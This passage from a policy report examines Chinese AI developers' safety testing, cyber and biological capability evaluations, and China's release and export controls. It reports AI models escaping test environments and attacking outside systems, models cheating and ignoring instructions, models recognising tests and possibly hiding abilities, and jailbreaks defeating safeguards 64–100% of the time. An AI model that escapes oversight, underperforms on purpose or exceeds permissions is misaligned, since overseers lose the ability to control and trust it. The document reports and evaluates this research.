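Counting all 857 releases may make the companies look worse than they are. The average is about 95 releases per company, which suggests that many were minor versions or different sizes of the same model. A company that releases six sizes of a model and publishes tests of only the largest may score one out of six, even though the smaller ones are probably less dangerous. The period also begins before ChatGPT was released, when few developers anywhere published tests for catastrophic risks.

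Suppose, as a rough calculation, that only one release in ten was a major model and that every published safety result was for one of these. Then 31 of about 86 major models, or 36%, would have a published result, ten times the headline figure. But even on these assumptions, which strongly favour the companies, only nine of the 86 would have had one by launch.

The count may also overstate how much the companies test for dangerous capabilities, because a "safety evaluation" need not cover them. A table showing how often a chatbot produces insults could qualify. The number of Chinese models with published tests for hacking or biological weapons may therefore be well below 31.

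The figures cover only Chinese companies, so they do not show that those companies are worse than others. American developers also release many small models, surely some of them without safety results.

SemiAnalysis could count only what companies had published, and China Economic Review notes that the companies may have run tests privately. The count is strong evidence that they rarely tell the public about safety tests, but weak evidence about how often they run them.

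### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares Chinese and Western companies. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026.

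The table gives the overall result and the two areas closest to dangerous-capability testing. "Risk assessment" covers the tests companies have carried out, and "safety frameworks" covers their published policies. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Based in | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
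| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but so did Mistral, which is based in the EU, where the rules on frontier models are among the strictest. Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI overall. The clearest divide is between the top three companies and the rest, so it is hard to attribute weak disclosure to China alone.

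The evidence behind the grades is more informative than the grades. OpenAI, for instance, described tests of GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks and a search for flaws in widely used software. It rated the model's hacking ability "High" but below "Critical", partly because the model could not produce complete working attacks on well-protected real targets by itself. Readers can use the tests and reasoning to decide whether they agree with that rating.

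The Chinese entries are nearly empty. The institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk tests for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or DeepSeek's V4. The entry for Z.ai's GLM-5 records that Z.ai released the same version that had been through its final round of safety evaluations, but gives no details of them, so Z.ai apparently tested the model without explaining what it tested for.

Z.ai did publish one relevant result, GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute judged this result unrelated to risk assessment, yet it listed the same benchmark among Anthropic's cyber risk tests of Claude Opus 4.7.

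Anthropic used its score to help judge how dangerous its model was, while Z.ai presented its score as an achievement. Both scores measure the same skill, so a company that advertises a model's ability to find vulnerabilities has already done part of a dangerous-capability test. To complete the test, it would also have to decide what score is too high.

The grades are a limited measure of testing because the institute relied mainly on public information, which it acknowledges makes it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Their failure to answer is weak evidence that they don't test, since xAI didn't answer either and had published several tests of its own model.

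Differences in law also affect the comparison, because California's SB 53 now requires some Western disclosure. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer public commitments partly because they deal with the government through other channels. That could explain why they don't publish safety policies, but not why they publish detailed scores for coding and mathematics without doing the same for biological risk.

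### Z.ai's delayed release

Z.ai changed its approach two months after the index's cut-off date. On August 14, 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

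GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That is almost twice GLM-5's score. Z.ai still presented the result as an achievement, but now also treated the model's cybersecurity skill as a reason for caution.

Z.ai planned to release the model in stages. Customers could use it through Z.ai's coding services from the start. Selected security partners would then examine it, other companies would get access through an API, and Z.ai would publish the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai used a classifier and a second monitor to catch harmful requests on its own servers. Neither would work on copies that people ran themselves, so for those Z.ai relied on training the model to refuse abuse while still helping defenders.

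Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds (quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Inferential Gap makes the same observation and contrasts the case with Moonshot, which published the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after launch. Moonshot's delay seems to have been meant to make the model run reliably for its partners, so a gap between launching a model and publishing its weights is not by itself a sign of safety testing.

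No Chinese law required Z.ai's two-week delay, which makes it the clearest public example of a Chinese developer acting voluntarily on a dangerous capability. It also suggests that competition does not always prevent such restraint. However, the delay was short, and Z.ai could earn money from the model in the meantime.

A more serious weakness was the plan's fixed publication date. Inferential Gap, which is otherwise complimentary, argues that Z.ai should not have committed to one. If testers found on the thirteenth day that users could easily strip out the safety training, Z.ai would have had to break its promise to customers or publish anyway. Z.ai also didn't say whether it would test the model after removing its refusals, as an attacker would, which is probably the most important test for open weights.

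*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also contrasts Z.ai with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Those companies can keep that requirement for as long as they like, whereas Z.ai intended its restrictions on the weights to be temporary.

In July, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company planned to commit resources on the order of 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) to interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Inferential Gap sees the plan as a sign of genuine interest but notes that the letter was also meant to justify the company's strategy to investors. The research could help detect deception, but it would not replace testing each model before release.

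### The state-led benchmark

A public benchmark could make private testing less opaque, because developers would all take the same tests. The benchmark that Chinese authorities began building in July 2026 seems unlikely to do this for dangerous capabilities. Chen reports that a research centre led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help develop it, and said that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs.

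The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None measures a model's ability to hack, help make a weapon or evade human control. The centre also plans to cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard lists the same number of risks and categories, so the centre may well have adopted that list, which contains no catastrophic capabilities.

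The planned methods, which include stress tests and fuzzing, are more demanding than a fixed set of questions. Fuzzing feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail. The centre also wants to reduce jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. These methods could reveal weak refusals, but not what the model could do once someone got past them.

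A draft standard from Shanghai for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among high-risk capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its testing section covers only cyber risks, but it lists specific ones, including writing malicious code, cracking passwords and exploiting vulnerabilities. The standard would be voluntary, and it is still uncertain whether it will be adopted nationally. Drafters could add these tests to the national benchmark without much trouble.

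### How to find out about private tests

Chinese developers may have reasons to test without publishing the results. Publishing a high score on a hacking test could attract criminals as well as customers, and could give the US government another argument for restrictions. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which Inferential Gap says makes Western institutions wary of working with it on safety. A company may also prefer to discuss an alarming result privately with officials.

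There are reasons to doubt that private testing is widespread, though. Good tests need specialists, computing power and time, and companies get no credit for them in the filing system. A company that had done the work could easily improve its reputation by publishing a short summary that left out anything useful to attackers. Few companies do this, which suggests that many have little to report. But that inference relies on the absence of published results, and DeepSeek shows how it could be wrong.

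Company statements alone can't establish whether Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities voluntarily. Better evidence would be a dated record for each major model showing what the developer tested, whether it first removed the model's refusals, what score it would have considered too high and what it did about the result. An outside evaluator could check these records without publishing the details, and Chinese officials could request them when inspecting providers.

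Employees could also report that a company skipped its tests or ignored the results, but they need a safe way to do so. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a whistleblowing policy. Among the Western companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had.

Outside tests of released models can also provide indirect evidence. If independent testers find a serious hacking or biological capability that the developer never mentioned, the developer either did not look for it or found it and did not report it publicly.

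## How dangerous are China's strongest models?

Chinese models became much better at hacking during 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and its American competitor Anthropic tested it and found it close to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations in April because of its skill at attacking software. Outside testers have published much less about whether Chinese models could help someone make a biological weapon.

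### How far they trail American models

Researchers usually measure the lag by matching a Chinese model with an American one of similar ability and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, gets similar results from its own tests. In April 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

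A difference of a month or two between such estimates means little. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, capabilities jump from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. Comparing it with the next stronger American model makes the lag look shorter, and comparing it with the next weaker one makes it look longer.

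Other sources give the gap as a percentage of test scores, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

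Percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models show why.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| CTF-Archive (285 hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

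All four models score near the maximum on the science questions, which leaves little room for a gap between them. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5. When an average includes many nearly solved tests, the overall gap between models can therefore shrink to a few percent even though a large difference in hacking skill remains.

The lag may also grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would still be within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

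### What government testers found about hacking

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker wants.

For these tests, CAISI switched off the filters that American companies place around their models, to measure the models' skill rather than their willingness to help. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and judged the model's overall hacking ability to be similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

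CAISI has a national interest in these results, which could bias its findings in either direction. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its stated tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Making Chinese models look dangerous would help justify restrictions on them, while making them look weak would make American companies look better.

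Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a useful check, although the UK is a close American ally and the institute depends on American companies for access to their models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6.

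AISI also ran GLM-5.2 through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models it tested in 2025.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results.

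| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |

Kimi K3 never gained full control of the browser software in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two strongest publicly released models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

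UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that one success that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had built in a route through it.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, similarly reports that Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks, including attacks on browsers, and was good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

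### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 arrived only a month after Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on September 17 CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The Anthropic researchers found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete working attacks by itself. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes GLM-5.3 as approaching Mythos Preview.

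Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for a slowdown in AI development, so it has reasons to make a cheap Chinese model look alarming. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large jump. Its October 30 report rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). As a rough check, doubling GLM-5.2's 21.4% on ExploitBench would give about 43%, a little above GPT-5.5 and well below Mythos Preview. The Japanese result may not carry over to ExploitBench, but it makes Anthropic's comparison more believable.

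Irregular's results are more moderate. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten. The model seems better at building an attack on a single program than at completing a long operation.

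### Biological weapons

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. The testers did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong account of how to grow a virus would have counted as a detailed answer.

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2's ability to do hacking and biology tasks, as well as its willingness to do risky ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and refused none of the risky ones.

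In an older result, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%. These figures come from *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

Chinese models contain a good deal of biological knowledge and will often discuss the dangerous parts. This is concerning, but written tests are a poor guide to laboratory skill, so it doesn't establish that a person with no training could use a model to make a pathogen.

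### How well the models resist misuse

Chinese models used to be easy to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models answered 8% (NIST, 2025).

GLM-5.2 did much better. It refused most of CAISI's 30 obviously malicious requests, even when CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on it. It also withstood every publicly available "hijacking" attack, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to take over an agent. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks.

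Whether a model refuses a harmful request seems to depend on how the request is worded. GLM-5.2 may refuse someone who announces a plan to rob a bank's customers, but help someone who presents the same attack as an ordinary technical job. American models have this problem too, since security professionals make similar requests for good reasons, but their developers can add filters and check who the customer is.

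Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but the model still lacked strong safeguards, according to Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's protected models. A company is likely to know its own model's defences better than its competitor's, so this comparison probably favours Anthropic. Even so, a 64% success rate would be enough for an attacker, who can try again after a failure.

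### Models that act without permission

In August 2026, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment built by the UK institute, according to The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026). Kimi K3 did not try to break into other organisations. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also escaped from tests in the preceding weeks, and some of those attacked outside systems, so the incident is not evidence that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones.

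The same caution applies to cheating, because American models also break rules. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model breaking rules to get results. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

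*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise when they are being tested. TC260 warns in version 3.0 of the framework that such models may hide their abilities. Low scores on dangerous-capability tests are therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than high scores, because a model can fail on purpose but is unlikely to complete a 32-step attack by luck.

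### Why open weights change the calculation

Z.ai cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded or monitor how they use them. AISI describes the risk of misuse from releasing a highly capable open-weight model as "persistent and irreversible".

Users who download GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals. CAISI tested the model with its refusals in place, so the results are a lower limit on how easy it is to misuse. Keeping weapons data out of training, as the framework recommends, is a more lasting safeguard than refusals, but it may not be permanent. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well at first, but further training could undo the effect in some cases.

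The lag behind American models therefore gives only temporary protection. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model with somewhat similar capabilities.

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw does not protect a hospital that takes a year to install the update. If the lag is five months, the hospital will spend seven months exposed to attackers who have a similar model and know about the flaw. A longer lag would shorten that exposure, but only faster updates would solve the problem.

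The models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model got less far, but at that price an attacker can afford to try many times.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can download the same models. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). A small software company that cannot get into Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders could use GLM-5.3 to check its own code without sending it to anyone.

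AISI adds that users can rely on an open model not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall is uncertain and probably depends on who they are. A large bank with a security team may benefit, while a town council with old computers and nobody to update them is more likely to suffer.

The lag also gives defenders an advantage, because by the time an open model reaches the level of Mythos Preview, the best-protected organisations may already be using a stronger one. This argument works for software, which people can patch, but it is much weaker for biology, where a vaccine may take far longer to make and distribute than a patch.

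Openness also makes independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without asking Z.ai, and Irregular did the same with Kimi K3. Outsiders can test a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. Under Chinese standards, outside bodies and security researchers would test and audit open models, according to The Straits Times. However, testers who download a model after its release can warn people about it but cannot stop others from downloading it. Nobody can read a dangerous skill directly from a model's weights either, because they are billions of numbers.

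### Has a Chinese model crossed a threshold used elsewhere?

The easiest threshold to check is the EU's, which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. Irregular gives Kimi K3's active parameters as 104 billion, so Moonshot would have crossed the EU's line if it used more than about 16 trillion tokens:

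10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion

Developers of large models often use that much text, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. It is much less likely to be above California's threshold, which is ten times higher and would take about 160 trillion tokens to reach.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.5 as "High" but below "Critical" is a better guide to hacking danger than training compute is. A Chinese model that did as well on the same tests would be a strong candidate for the same rating. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.3 has probably reached its level if Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 approaches Mythos Preview, which scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. The evidence would be stronger if GLM-5.3 gained full control in about 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks and finished the simulated network in most of its attempts, as the best American models did in the summer.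 Irregular's three scenarios out of 13 make a "Critical" rating look unlikely.

For biological weapons, the most convincing evidence would be a trial in which beginners attempted safe but realistic laboratory work, some with a Chinese model and others with only the internet. If the group with the model did far better, the model would have reached the kind of threshold at which American companies add safeguards. The evaluations of Chinese models listed by NIST and AISI do not include such a trial. Methods for measuring how much help a model gives are still developing, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance until February 2027. Until someone runs such a trial, a Chinese model could cross the biological threshold without anyone outside its developer knowing.

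Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, but that falls well short of the loss of control in which a model keeps itself running while people try to shut it down. None of these outside tests found a Chinese model that could do that.

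## Could China's controls on release and export be used against dangerous capabilities?

The Chinese state already decides which AI services may reach the public, and in October 2026 it proposed controls on AI exports too. Some analysts therefore expect Beijing to act faster than other governments once it considers a model too dangerous. It probably has the power to do so. But officials designed these controls for other purposes, and the export proposal is most lenient on publishing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse.

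### The argument that the gate is already built

Hogue-Spears makes the fullest version of the argument in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Washington had to improvise its controls on Anthropic and OpenAI within a month, whereas China published its filing rules in 2023 and companies already know how to comply. Baidu, for example, launched its chatbot 16 days after the rules took effect. To cover dangerous capabilities, the CAC could require companies to disclose advanced hacking and autonomous skills in their filings, set conditions on who may use a model, and look more closely at changes made after filing. Those changes matter because a model that cannot break into a network alone may be able to do so once a developer gives it new tools.

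Hogue-Spears expects a dangerous Chinese model to reach the public in stages. State agencies and trusted institutions would test it first, other customers would then use it through a monitored API, and consumers would eventually get a weaker version. Others agree that the government has the means to control releases. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that the government could already require company safety frameworks, and Lawfare calls registration "a survival condition" for companies in the Chinese market.

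According to Hogue-Spears, all this "requires no new legal theory", only new standards. The claim is plausible for testing, because the 2023 measures require a security assessment without saying what it must contain. A new standard could therefore add a hacking test to the question banks. The claim is less plausible for an order to keep weights private, because a Chinese government department may not create new obligations without a basis in higher law.

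### What happened when a model came close

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what Beijing would do if a Chinese developer built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The developer might publish it, or the state might keep it secret or arrange a staged release that began with ministries and large state companies. Of the four staff members who gave odds, two thought a staged release most likely, one thought it as likely as publication, and one thought secrecy most likely.

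Within weeks, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 provided something close to this test. Z.ai itself decided to delay publishing the weights for two weeks. Nobody has reported that a ministry got the model first or that an official asked for more time. The outcome was therefore closest to simple publication, which only one of the four had rated as highly as any other outcome.

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test, since it did worse on long attacks than on short ones and officials may not have seen it as a Chinese Mythos. They may also have approved it privately. ChinaTalk notes that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval for a very capable model. ChinaTalk's podcast on the same subject went further, calling an unannounced frontier release "very bold and self-destructive behavior". But if officials did approve GLM-5.3, they let through a model whose safeguards Anthropic's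 researchers found weak, and if nobody asked them, the developer was able to release it without their approval.

### Testers, and a way to choose what they test

Filing checks a model's training data and answers, and it exempts models that a company keeps in-house. A new standard could change what filing checks but not the in-house exemption, because the measures themselves set that exemption.

The regulator would also need people who can test for dangerous skills, which takes far more expertise than judging a chatbot's answers. China has such people in its laboratories, companies and security services, but most have a conflict of interest. One of ChinaTalk's writers worries that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. The Ministry of State Security, a spy agency, has a different conflict, because it may want to use a model that is good at breaking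 into foreign networks.

The number of testers depends on how many models they have to examine. Providers filed 133 services in September and October 2026, a period of nearly nine weeks. If five people needed two weeks for each, the CAC would need about 150 full-time testers:

133 × 5 × 2 = 1,330 person-weeks, and 1,330 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 153

If only seven of the services used a new frontier model, eight testers would be enough. Testing every chatbot's capabilities would be wasteful, so the CAC would need a rule for picking out the few powerful models. The filing process has no such rule, but the commerce ministry has now drafted one for exports.

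### From the summer talks to the October draft

The draft followed months of concern about losing Chinese technology. In April 2026, the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. In May, Chinese legal experts discussed how to regulate open-source AI and proposed three tiers, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only within China.

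In early July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had held meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's best models. The commerce ministry led the talks and the planning agency attended, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

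Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that the United States might use it against China. Keeping Chinese models in China would do little to reduce either danger.

On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). The public could comment until November 15. As of October 28, the ministries had published no final version.

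### How the draft defines a powerful model

The draft defines models by compute, size and capability. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item, and South Wind Window's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the same limits for models and more detail on agents. These are the main entries for software.

| Technology | What brings it under the draft | Proposed treatment |
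|---|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10^26 training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Licence needed |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | The data | Export ban |
| Advanced agents | For example, breaking a task into 20 or more steps, coordinating 60 or more agents, or using 200 or more tools, with minimum success rates | Licence needed |
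| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | The use and the performance | Export ban |
| AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | The function | Export ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | The function | Licence needed |

The compute threshold of 10^26 training operations is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. A model needs to meet only one of the three conditions. South Wind Window reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 probably used far less compute than the threshold, so the size condition can cover a model that the compute condition does not. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, meets only the ranking condition. The draft would not restrict DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or the open version of Qwen3.8-Max,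 because their weights are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so this exemption does not apply to it. The ministry itself has not named any models.

The top-ten condition is the first capability threshold for frontier models in an official Chinese draft rule. The annex bases the ranking on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. But the ranking measures a model's performance relative to its competitors, so it could restrict an excellent translation model that is no use to an attacker. A small model trained on virus data could meet none of the three conditions and still be dangerous. A model could also drop out of the top ten because others improved, while remaining just as capable of helping someone make a pathogen.

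The thresholds for agents are better indicators of danger. An agent that can plan 20 steps ahead and complete at least 90% of them has much of what it needs for a long cyberattack, such as the 32-step attack in the British institute's simulated network. But the draft's threshold applies regardless of what the steps are for, so an agent that books business trips could also meet it.

The two entries on hacking come closest to naming a dangerous capability, but it is unclear whether they apply to general-purpose models. If they do, they would ban the export of nearly every Chinese frontier model, because almost any strong coding model can write malicious code if its refusals fail. The ministry says the vast majority of AI technologies will remain freely exportable, which suggests that it has specialised attack systems in mind.

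### Which exports need permission

The commerce ministry explained the rules in a Q&A, reproduced in full in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an API, website or app, because the model would stay with the developer. Installing it locally abroad would fall under the controls, but a developer that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

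Open-source releases would also get automatic licences, which the ministry says are granted almost as soon as a company reports the export. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a model with 2.2 trillion parameters that can break into hospital networks, and a bank in Malaysia wants to run a private copy on its own servers. The developer would need a licence, and the ministry could examine the bank and its plans. If the developer published the weights instead, the licence would be automatic, and both the bank and a criminal group could then install the model without any licence.

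One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the ministries finish the list, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The main items on the registration form are the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and value, and these do not include safety test results.

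On October 22, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licensing of their models. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the procedure for some of its models. Both companies had finished within a week of the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the registration an approval, but Token Runner points out that it is not a licence. The registrations are good evidence that officials now treat publishing weights as an export and want to know about it, but they do not show that officials examined what the models can do.

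### A rule that protects technology

The ministry gives safety as one reason for the controls. It says that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to the worry that frontier models could greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

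But the rule is designed mainly to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said it was needed to protect national security and prevent the "outflow of core technologies". According to South Wind Window, the Manus case played an important part in shaping the policy. The same draft also restricts methods for making solar panels, which pose no comparable danger.

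A rule meant to protect China's technology stops mattering once that technology is public, which is when the danger of catastrophic misuse is greatest. Such a rule also only needs to keep models from foreign competitors, but an attacker inside China could do as much damage to a Chinese power grid as one abroad. The draft would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model within China.

The ministry also promises to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep a lead over competitors. Removing them might be safe for hacking capabilities, if defenders have repaired the flaws that an older model can find. It would be a mistake for biological capabilities, since a newer model does not make people resistant to a virus.

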